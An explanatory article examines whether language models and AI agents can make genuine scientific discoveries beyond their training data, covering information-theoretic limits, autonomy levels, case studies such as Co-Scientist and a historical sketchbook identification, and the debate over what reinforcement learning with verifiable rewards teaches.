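# How far tool use, autonomy and self-improvement let AI systems go beyond their training data and human oversight

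## The claim that AI cannot know more than its training data

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers collect a very large body of writing, code and other records, called the training data. They then adjust billions of numbers inside the program, called parameters, until it gives high probability to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next in that data. The parameters stay fixed after training. When a person types a prompt, the model continues it piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind.

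Developers also build models into larger systems. A tool is anything outside the model that it can call to get a result, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or a laboratory robot. An agent is a model with a goal, some tools and permission to take many steps without a person approving each one. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it memory, instructions and sometimes helper agents. Researchers now use agents to look for new materials, drugs and proofs, so the old question of whether a machine that learned from existing records can discover something that is not in them has become a practical one.

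A common answer is no. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, give it in a strong form. They hold that a language model only interpolates within its training data, and that it fails at any task that needs extrapolation beyond them, causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not encode, or information from after the data end. The argument behind this and similar claims has two premises and a conclusion:

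1. Everything a model knows about the world comes from its training data.
2. Processing data adds no information about the world.
3. So a model cannot discover anything that its training data lack.

Kimuya and colleagues tested their version of the claim on a single electrical circuit, a short circuit across diodes, which hold the voltage down. They had a model generate the readings such a circuit would give and compared these with real measurements. The generated readings fitted Ohm's law far too closely, to about 10⁻¹⁷ ohm, while the real ones scattered by about 0.006 ohm. Even with the full experimental procedure in the prompt, the model's voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, in the wrong operating range. That is a real failure, since a competent physicist who had never touched the circuit would probably get the range right. But one circuit is weak evidence for a general law, and inventing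 measurements is a strange test of discovery. The general argument deserves more careful consideration, because its premise about processing rests on a theorem.

### What the data-processing inequality rules out

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of an unknown quantity X, written H(X), is the average number of bits it takes to state its value. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Now suppose that Y depends on X, and that someone computes Z from Y alone, perhaps with the help of dice that have nothing to do with X. The data-processing inequality then holds:

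I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing data cannot increase the information it holds about another variable. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) applies this limit to a learning machine. The machine's output Y can hold no more information about an unknown mechanism M in the world than the observations D and background knowledge B hold together, or I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B).

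A model cannot work out the unmeasured digits of the gravitational constant from its training data. Physicists know the constant to about five significant figures, and no accepted theory predicts its value. If all ten values are equally likely for a later digit that no experiment has resolved, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The training data contain none of that information, so the model's guess will be right one time in ten. A bigger model or a longer chain of reasoning would not improve those odds, because finding the digit requires a better instrument.

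An unproved theorem is a different case. Suppose a statement follows from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, which appear in many textbooks, but nobody has found the proof. The axioms already determine that the statement is true, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about it. Both sides of the inequality are therefore zero, and it has no bearing on whether a reasoner with limited computing power will find the proof.

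Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat this as an apparent paradox. Deterministic processing cannot increase information in the standard sense, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength without human data, using only the rules and games against itself. They attribute the paradox to the standard theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. They define epiplexity as the structure that a limited observer can extract from data, and show that computation can increase it. Zenil and colleagues would rather say that the information stays the same and access to it grows, a difference that is largely about the meaning of "information".

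Zenil and colleagues give the example of a row of n boxes, one of which is marked. The full row determines the marked box's position, M, but a searcher who has opened only b boxes has, on average, log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits of information about M. With 1,024 boxes, the searcher has zero bits at the start, 5.5 bits after opening half of them, and 10 bits at the end, even though the row stays the same throughout.

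The word "lack" in the conclusion can mean that nothing in the data bears on a fact, or that nobody has yet worked the fact out from the data. The inequality rules out discovery only in the first case.

The premise that everything comes from training data is also false for many agents. An agent that reads a thermometer or orders a chemical assay gets observations that were not in its training set. The inequality still applies, but D now includes those observations. Their value depends on the experiment.

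The statistical version of this claim needs its own reply. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) start from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 theory of why models make false statements. That theory assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that every statement absent from the training data is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that, under those assumptions, no learning algorithm can make discoveries. The expected probability that an algorithm puts on unseen truths is at most about e⁻ᵐ, where m grows as truths become rarer.

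They then drop the assumption of equal likelihood and instead posit a frontier of statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. A model can then make discoveries, but at the risk of producing falsehoods. If the frontier statements it produces are true with average probability γ, the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among them is γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 1/2 there is one falsehood for each discovery, and at γ = 1/10 there are nine. The impossibility result therefore depends on the assumption that known facts give no hint about unknown ones, which is false in chemistry, for example. Theorems about a model's support address the separate question of whether a particular model gives these statements enough probability ever to produce them.

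### Limits that people run together

When someone says that an AI system "cannot" discover something, there may be any of several obstacles, and these have different remedies. Nearly all of them arise in the search for a solid battery electrolyte, the layer that carries ions between a battery's electrodes. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this search as its running example.

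- Missing information. Published papers seldom record which synthesis routes produce impurities, or which families of material several groups tried and quietly dropped. Training on more papers of the same kind will not supply this.
- Too little computation. A quantum-mechanical calculation for one candidate takes hours, and there are a great many candidates.
- No way to verify. The calculation returns only a proxy for stability. A system could have the right material on its list and no means of picking it out.
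- No physical access. Somebody or something has to make the material, which can take months.
- No permission. A laboratory may own a robotic furnace and decide not to let an agent run it.

Missing information and too little computation are the easiest to confuse. Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* separates them with a puzzle about packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. If the packer knows all the sizes in advance, exhaustive search would find the best packing, although it is too slow to be practical for long lists. If the items arrive one by one and each must go into a bin at once, the best choice depends on sizes that nobody has seen yet. More computing power helps with the known list, but with unseen items it can improve only the packer's rule of thumb for choosing a bin.

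Money, instruments or a change of policy can overcome all the obstacles in the battery example, but some limits cannot be overcome. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop, though individual cases may be easy. Other questions are undecidable in the same sense. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until exact prediction fails, though Finzi and colleagues point out that a limited observer can still learn the long-run statistics, much as climate is more predictable than next month's weather. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, adds a limit he calls computational irreducibility. Even when scientists know the rules of a system, the only way to find out how it behaves may be to run it step by step.

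As Zenil and colleagues note, different mechanisms can also produce the same observations, and fitting those observations more closely will not show which mechanism is at work. An intervention often will, but no evidence can distinguish two theories that agree about every possible observation.

These lasting limits also apply to human scientists. They support the remark in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) that even AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, but they give no reason to expect AI to stop at what people already know.

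### Grades of novelty and levels of autonomy

A result can be new in three senses. It is new to the model if neither the training data nor the prompt contained it, much as Pythagoras' theorem is new to a schoolchild who works it out unaided. It is new to humanity if no person had it before. For example, a research team had a language model write candidate rules for the bin-packing puzzle, scored each rule by running it, and ended with one that, according to Duede and Friedman, nobody had considered. A result is new in concept if it introduces an idea that changes how people frame a subject, as natural selection did.

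Each grade of novelty requires different evidence. Showing that a result is new to the model requires a search of its training data, which developers rarely publish. Showing that it is new to humanity requires a search of the literature. Whether it is conceptually new is a matter of judgement, often made over years. Importance is a separate question, since a result can be new to humanity and interest no one.

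Autonomy is the share of decisions that a system takes without human choice or correction. Bisht and colleagues call a system a co-scientist as long as people keep at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiment or interpreting the results. A finer scale follows the decisions themselves:

| Level | What the system decides | What people decide |
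|---|---|---|
| 0 | The content of one answer | The question, each next step and what to believe |
| 1 | Which ideas or designs to propose | Which proposals to pursue and how to test them |
| 2 | How to carry out a task | The task, and whether the result is right |
| 3 | Hypotheses, experiments and their interpretation | The goal, the budget and when to stop |
| 4 | The goal as well | Whether to run the system at all |

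Whether an AI system produces new knowledge is a separate question from how much human oversight it has. The packing rule was new to humanity, yet people chose the problem, wrote the scoring function and tested the final rule. An agent that moves files and rewrites routine code overnight with nobody watching has considerable autonomy but may produce nothing new. Even a proven limit on what AI can know would therefore not keep a system under control, since an agent can do harm with widely available facts.

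Zenil and colleagues make a related distinction between how autonomous a system is and whether it is cut off from evidence. A system that needs almost no human labour can still read instruments and have its conjectures independently checked. People can also supervise every step of a model that has no contact with the world beyond its training data.

### How to test whether a result is new

The main difficulty is contamination, which means the model has already seen the answer or a strong hint of it. Researchers deal with this in three ways.

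Researchers can test whether a model goes beyond its training data by setting it unpublished problems, or problems whose answers appeared only after those data end. Uzunoglu and colleagues do this with materials and DNA sequences. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests trying a model on a recent discovery to see whether it starts generating the right questions. The method takes few resources, but researchers must know when the training data end, and a model's effective cutoff can differ from its stated one.

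Researchers can test the claim in an invented world, where they control exactly what the model has seen. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), researchers trained small models on arithmetic without zero, then gave them problems that need it. The step was hard for the models, and earlier training on ordinary language helped. However, results from a small model in a toy world may reveal little about a large one in the real world.

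Researchers can also test the claim by training a model only on texts up to a fixed date and asking it for what came next. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed using a 1911 cutoff to see whether a model could arrive at general relativity (*DeepMind CEO*, Asia Business Daily). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes rediscovery of known breakthroughs as a general test. The model has to be built from old text, because later knowledge still affects a current model's answers even when it is told to forget everything after a given year (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

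Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present such a model, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text from before 1931. They name later work as possible targets, including Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. But it is hard to keep later facts out of the model. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that Talkie correctly names the US president of 1936. Such facts can enter through modern library stamps and editors' notes in scanned books, or through the example conversations that developers use to turn a raw model into a chatbot.

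Luo and colleagues built their own model from texts up to 1913, with stricter filters. It answers 43% of an easy set of school science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. If the 1913 model failed to reinvent relativity, nobody could tell whether AI is limited in what it can discover or this model was too weak.

### Whether recombination counts as discovery

Some scientists and philosophers would not call it discovery if a system passed such a test by joining facts already in its data. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) adopts Einstein's picture of science, in which a scientist jumps from experience to new axioms and then reasons deductively from them. He grants that models have mastered pattern-finding and are rapidly mastering formal proof, but he argues that they lack abduction, the ability to form a new explanatory hypothesis. He uses general relativity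 as his example because Einstein had so few observations to generalise from.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them all perfectly and still never found radio waves, which were discovered through a new theory. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that crystallographers considered impossible. Bisht and colleagues think a model that had learned this consensus would likely have thrown the observation away. Some philosophers raise a separate objection, that a discoverer must show competence in the field and insight into that competence, and they doubt that AI systems have either.

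Duede and Friedman reply with the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed "scruff" on a radio telescope's chart that she could not explain. She had found the first pulsar, and it would be absurd to say that she did not discover it just because others explained it. On their account, to discover something is to reveal or bridge a gap in knowledge, whatever goes on inside the discoverer, so the packing rule counts as a discovery. They have more trouble explaining why pocket calculators do not make discoveries. They say a calculator only speeds up work that people could in principle do already, but people could in principle have searched for the packing rule too.

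Requiring more than recombination may also exclude too much human science. Bisht and colleagues describe Claude Shannon's founding of information theory as a union of probability theory and electrical engineering, and they accept that models can make connections of that kind. Shechtman's case doesn't separate people from machines very well either, since his colleagues were hostile to the finding for years. Finzi and colleagues question the idea that a model can only imitate its sources. To predict the murderer's name in a detective story, a model has to infer it from the clues, whereas the author may have picked a culprit first and written the clues afterwards.

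RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicts that the debate will not be settled soon, because "useful" and even "novel" are fuzzy words in practice. According to the commentary, chaining well-known facts into a new one is not very hard, but finding one that matters is. The sceptics' best cases, relativity and radio, were new concepts, so they do not show that a model cannot use familiar ideas to produce results that are new to humanity. A new compound or proof works the same whether or not philosophers agree to call it a discovery.

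## Hypotheses assembled from published research

A scientist can read only a small part of published research, mostly within one field. Two papers may therefore together imply something that neither author knew, and this can go unnoticed for years because nobody has read both. Looking for such implications is called literature-based discovery. It is the simplest way for a system to produce something new to humanity without making new observations.

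### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, supplied the standard example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In Raynaud's disease, cold or stress makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes constrict sharply. One group of medical papers reported that patients tend to have thick blood, platelets that clump easily and vessels that constrict too readily. Another group reported that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner, platelets less likely to clump and vessels less likely to constrict. Neither group cited the other. Swanson combined the findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

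One literature links A (fish oil) to B (blood viscosity), another links B to C (Raynaud's disease), and the new hypothesis links A to C. This is a guess, because thick blood might be a by-product of the disease, in which case thinning it would not help patients. Such guesses are also far too easy to make, since ten thousand medical topics form about 50 million pairs and a middle term as common as "inflammation" would connect many of them. The hard part is choosing which pairs deserve a trial, which Swanson did by reading and judgement.

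Three years later, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil and then exposed them to cold. Among patients with no underlying illness, 5 of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The trial was small, and it supported the hypothesis only for some patients.

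### Generating and ranking hypotheses by machine

Co-Scientist, a system that Google built on its Gemini language models, automates both the guessing and the choosing. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described it in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025). A scientist types in a research goal, and several copies of the model with different instructions then take turns:

1. Some search the literature and propose hypotheses, partly by staging debates between imagined experts.
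2. Others criticise each proposal as a referee would, checking its assumptions and whether someone has already published it.
3. A ranking agent runs a tournament. It compares proposals two at a time, often through a simulated debate, and picks a winner.
4. Further agents revise the leading proposals, combine them or simplify them, and enter the new versions in the tournament. A summary of recurring faults goes back to the agents for the next round.

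The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two hypotheses have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), so a hypothesis with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time. A hypothesis gains points when it wins, and gains more for beating a highly rated rival. But the judge is a language model, so the rating measures how persuasive the model finds a hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues found that higher ratings went with more correct answers on difficult science questions, but those questions had known answers, which new hypotheses lack.

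They therefore asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and had some of its proposals tested in a laboratory. Specialists chose five of the suggested drugs, and three of these reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. One of the three was binimetinib, a cancer drug that doctors had already tried in leukaemia patients, which makes the result less surprising. A stronger result came from KIRA6, a compound with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia, which halved cell survival at a concentration of 13 nanomolar in one cell line. However, many cancer drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, so without a comparison group it is hard to know how impressive three out of five is.

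The liver-fibrosis test compared Co-Scientist with a human expert, Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who was looking for existing drugs that could treat this scarring of the liver. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Peltz picked two drugs from his own reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of his worked in human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted the regeneration of liver cells. The result favors Co-Scientist, but the sample is very small. If the five drugs had been divided at random between Peltz and Co-Scientist, both successful drugs would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

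FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin, a system that also analyses the results of the experiments it suggests. People chose the disease, dry macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. Robin read the literature and suggested helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris. It then proposed a laboratory test and a ranked list of drugs. Researchers chose drugs from the list, ran the experiments and gave Robin the data, along with specialists' instructions for analysing it. Robin picked out a drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK and proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity. In a second round, it suggested ripasudil, another ROCK-blocking drug, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

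Ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor, increased the clearing of debris in cultured cells, but nobody had shown that it helps patients. Other groups had already studied ROCK inhibitors in retinal cells, so only the choice of this drug for this form of the disease was new. Robin falls between levels 2 and 3 on the scale of autonomy from the previous section, because it chose the hypotheses and interpreted the data, but people ran every experiment and could drop any proposal.

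### Whether the answer was already there

A drug that works in a dish could still have been an obvious candidate. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, seemed to have a cleaner test because he had an unpublished answer. His team studies mobile pieces of DNA that help to spread antibiotic resistance. These elements build their own protein shell but lack a tail, which a virus uses to attach to a bacterium and inject DNA. Tails fit only certain hosts, so it was puzzling that the same element turned up in quite different species. After most of a decade, the team found that the elements take tails from various viruses and use them to enter new hosts.

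In 2024 Penadés described the puzzle to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations and ranked his team's first. According to Google DeepMind, he was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

But much of the answer had already been published. In 2023 the team had published a paper reporting that these elements take tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist had that paper. At the time, the researchers thought that an element could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They had not published their later finding that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had been published, "but in different bits".

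The missing step was therefore fairly short, and the system may have found it easily because it did not start from the assumption that had held the team back. The inference was still correct, and Co-Scientist ranked it first out of five, so Penadés did not have to pick it out of a long list. The team's ten years went into working out how the elements behave, noticing the puzzle and proving the answer. Penadés's question and the 2023 paper gave Co-Scientist much of that work, and it did not prove the answer, so the match doesn't support the popular claim that a machine did ten years' work in two days. One of the other four explanations may be a better sign of its usefulness, since Penadés told the BBC that his team had never thought of it and had begun to work on it.

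The facts are less settled in the dispute over Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Biologists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told them to search gene databases for interesting new ones. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), 949 agent sessions ran for 21.5 hours without human intervention and covered 1.94 billion protein clusters. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences next to a reverse transcriptase gene in a virus that infects bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the newly found system does. Other scientists had published the virus's genome in 2021 and identified the enzyme, but they had not described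 the repeats or a nearby partner gene.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his group had recognised the repeats more than a year before the announcement. They had not published this, but they had used Claude throughout, and Mestre had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system. He was also struck that Anthropic's agents had turned to the same 2022 experiment on viral RNA that his group had reanalysed.

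Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he cannot prove that the company took his work. He considers it more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's report did not give the exact prompts, so outsiders can't check this.

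Some evidence suggests that the agents could have found the repeats independently. Anthropic gave the relevant DNA to seven of its models, and when the sequence was in the prompt, the four most capable noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. In the same week, a team including Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside another family of enzymes, which it had found with a model trained only on DNA. Evidently, a model can notice such a pattern without a leak. But Anthropic gave the seven models the right stretch of DNA, and Mestre's doubts are partly about how the agents found it so quickly. Only Anthropic can search its training data and session logs for the answer.

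Even if Anthropic is right about everything, some researchers already knew of the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told reporters that many people in the field knew of Mestre's work. Claude's finding was new to the published record, and a literature search could not have established more than that.

### Answers that could not have leaked

One way around this difficulty is to check the system's answer against evidence it has almost certainly never seen. That happened in November 2026 with a sketchbook from 1808, owned by Yale University, which shows a journey from Montreal to Fort William on Lake Superior. Thousands of people travelled that route, and Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, had tried for years to identify the artist. He gave the images to GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model with web access, along with two suggestions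 of his own, both of which were wrong. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes* reports that the model named the Vicomte de Chabot, a French aristocrat and British officer Humphries had never heard of.

Obozrevatel's *ШІ розгадав 200-річну історичну "загадку" за 22 хвилини* describes the chain of documents. The diary of Joseph Frobisher, a former fur trader, mentioned that Chabot left on the usual route in early June 1808 and came back in August. A letter placed him at Fort St Joseph, which appears in the sketchbook. The model then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis that cited Chabot's own travel diary, and told Humphries where to get copies on microfilm. The thesis was about families who fled the French Revolution, and Humphries says in Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâsı, 200 yılı aşan gizemi çözdü* that historians of the fur trade would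 never read it. As in Swanson's case, the two literatures had no readers in common.

When the microfilm arrived, the diary's handwriting matched the captions in the sketchbook, as did its dates and places. In the entry for 18 June 1808, Chabot wrote that he had made a sketch and described the view of Fort St Joseph that appears in the book. This is much stronger evidence than a match with somebody's unpublished idea, because the model made a prediction about a document that Humphries had yet to order from an archive. Another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the same man but did not find the diary. Yale's catalogue still lists the artist as unknown, and nobody has published an independent check, as iXBT's *GPT-6.2 Astra раскрыла автора рисунков 1808 года* (2026) points out.

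Humphries thinks a person could have solved it, but only with enormous effort, because the documents mention hundreds of people and they would have had to check each one. The model's advantage was that it could follow so many leads. He needed three working days just to write up the result.

Researchers can also prevent leaks by cutting off the training data at a fixed date. The best results of this kind come from a much simpler model. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a program on 3.3 million abstracts to represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. They then looked for materials whose lists were close to that of the word "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity), but which no abstract had yet connected with it.

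They repeated this using only abstracts published up to various past years. On average, the program's top 50 candidates were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. Using abstracts from before 2009, the program ranked a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium among its top five, and other scientists reported it as an excellent thermoelectric in 2012. However, the eightfold figure measures what scientists went on to study, so it partly reflects the program's ability to predict research trends.

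The developers of Talkie and the 1913 model, the date-limited conversational models described earlier, have not reported a comparable result.

### The range of machine-made ideas

In nearly all these cases, an expert in the field supplied a precise question. The results are less impressive when researchers ask a system for any new idea. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used AI systems to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from cryo-electron microscopy to offshore wind. They used five setups, including a version of Co-Scientist, and five language models. They started each run with five related papers and asked for novel ideas.

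To compare the ideas with human papers, the study turned each text into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together. The AI ideas were about 7.5% less spread out, with an average distance of 0.554 between two ideas in the same area, compared with 0.599 for human papers. They were also closer to the papers they started from, at a distance of 0.322, compared with an average of 0.410 for human papers that cited those starting papers. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the topics that became most common in their field the following year, compared with 36.5% for the human papers. The AI ideas were more bunched together than the human papers in eleven of the twelve fields, all except mathematics.

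These gaps are consistent but not huge, and the comparison somewhat favors the humans. A paper may cite another in passing and be about something quite different, which would increase the human distances. Four of the five models were also small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, but size does not account for the result, since the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, an earlier study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), specialists rated AI ideas about language models as more novel than those of human experts, without knowing which were which. But the same weakness appeared when the researchers had the model write 4,000 ideas on a topic, and only about 200 were different from one another.

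Google DeepMind observes that agents tuned for originality are more likely to make errors than agents tuned for caution, which drift towards what is already known. Somebody has to find those errors, and testing ideas in a laboratory is much slower than producing them.

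## What reasoning, reward training and software tools add

Most of the systems in the previous section combined facts that people had already published. A model can also work out something that no document states, as a student does when solving a new equation. How far it gets depends on how long it reasons, how its developers trained it, and whether it can run programs or look things up.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

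A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, the word or piece of a word that it produces next. That calculation must be enough if the model has to answer a hard problem straight away. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, they become part of the text it is continuing, and later steps can build on them. By the data-processing inequality, a chain of thought adds no information about the world, but it gives the model more computation with which to use the information it has. Mistakes also carry forward, so if each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects itself, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time.

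The model can also simply try again. It picks each token partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem usually differ. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Researchers average this chance over many problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different values of pass@256. A model with a 1% chance on every problem has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%, while a model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others scores 1% on both.

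Researchers have to estimate p, so they draw n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n include at least one correct attempt. This probability is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Models solve many more competition mathematics problems when they get repeated attempts. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American contest for strong school students. The model solved 52% in one attempt and 87% within 256. But this measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct. To pick out the right answer, a user needs a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an output is correct, such as a set of tests for a program. Guessing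 can also raise the score, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

### Training on checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, tries to make rare successes common. It often starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. A typical round goes as follows:

1. Developers supply problems with known answers, or programming tasks with tests.
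2. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight.
3. A verifier gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group. In a common method called GRPO, attempt i gets the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s, where r̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation.
5. The program adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in the others less likely. It then starts a new round, and a training run may have hundreds.

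If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including the irrelevant ones. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the problem in that round. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that all eight fail 92.3% of the time when each attempt has a 1% chance of success.

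The verifier adds some outside information, but at most one bit for each reward of 0 or 1. In mathematics, the developers usually need to know the answers in advance, so training reveals nothing new about those problems. The model can discover something new only later, when it applies what it has learned to an unsolved problem.

### The support theorem

A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. An earlier version of *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, contained a theorem that RLVR cannot make a model produce outputs outside the base model's support. By this theorem, RLVR will never find a correct solution to which the base model gives a probability of zero.

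An idealised form of the training shows why. Suppose it maximises reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best solution multiplies the old probability of every correct output by the same factor, e^β, and then rescales everything to add up to one. Here β is large when the penalty is weak. If correct outputs had a total probability of w at the start, they end with

w·e^β / (w·e^β + 1 − w)

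With β = 10, a chance of one in a thousand rises to 96%, but a chance of zero stays at zero because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

The theorem is true but excludes almost nothing. Standard models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every text of finite length is therefore in the model's support, including proofs that nobody has found. A program that types letters at random also has every such text in its support. Wu and colleagues make this point in the current version of their paper and instead ask which questions a model answers correctly with a probability above some small threshold ε.

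The difference between zero and very rare matters because a solution consists of many choices. Suppose a proof depends on 20 of them, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will write the whole proof about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raises each chance to 90%, it will succeed 12% of the time. It would be correct to say that training only reweighted what was already there, and also that the model learned to do something new. However, the base model would almost never produce the whole proof in a group of eight attempts, so it would have to learn the separate choices from easier problems.

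### The dispute over what reward training teaches

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, began the dispute by comparing models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reward training, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

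Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model to find solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. The base model might have guessed some of its correct answers, so they read its working on the hardest problems it had answered correctly. They found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 school-level word problems, and for 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could judge. RLVR had the same effect in programming, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole result.

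Wu and colleagues compared models question by question. Their main example was ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and unusually long reward training. On a difficult graph-colouring task, its first attempt was right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts per question, both models solved every question. Across all the tests, a second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

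Some of these losses are hard to interpret. With 8,192 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the starting model solved 28 and the first version of ProRL solved 25. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. A model that gives more varied answers is more likely to reach the right one by chance, and reward training usually makes answers less varied. The result is therefore weak evidence of which model reasons better, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking only final answers can distort results when models get this many attempts.

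Zhou offers an explanation for the real losses. A rare correct solution seldom appears in a group of eight attempts, so training rarely reinforces it. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and makes the model's output more uniform, and the rare solution may become too unlikely to appear. Zhou tested this by holding the model close to its starting point on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. In three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and the number of problems solved with many attempts compared with ordinary GRPO, so at least part of the loss is avoidable.

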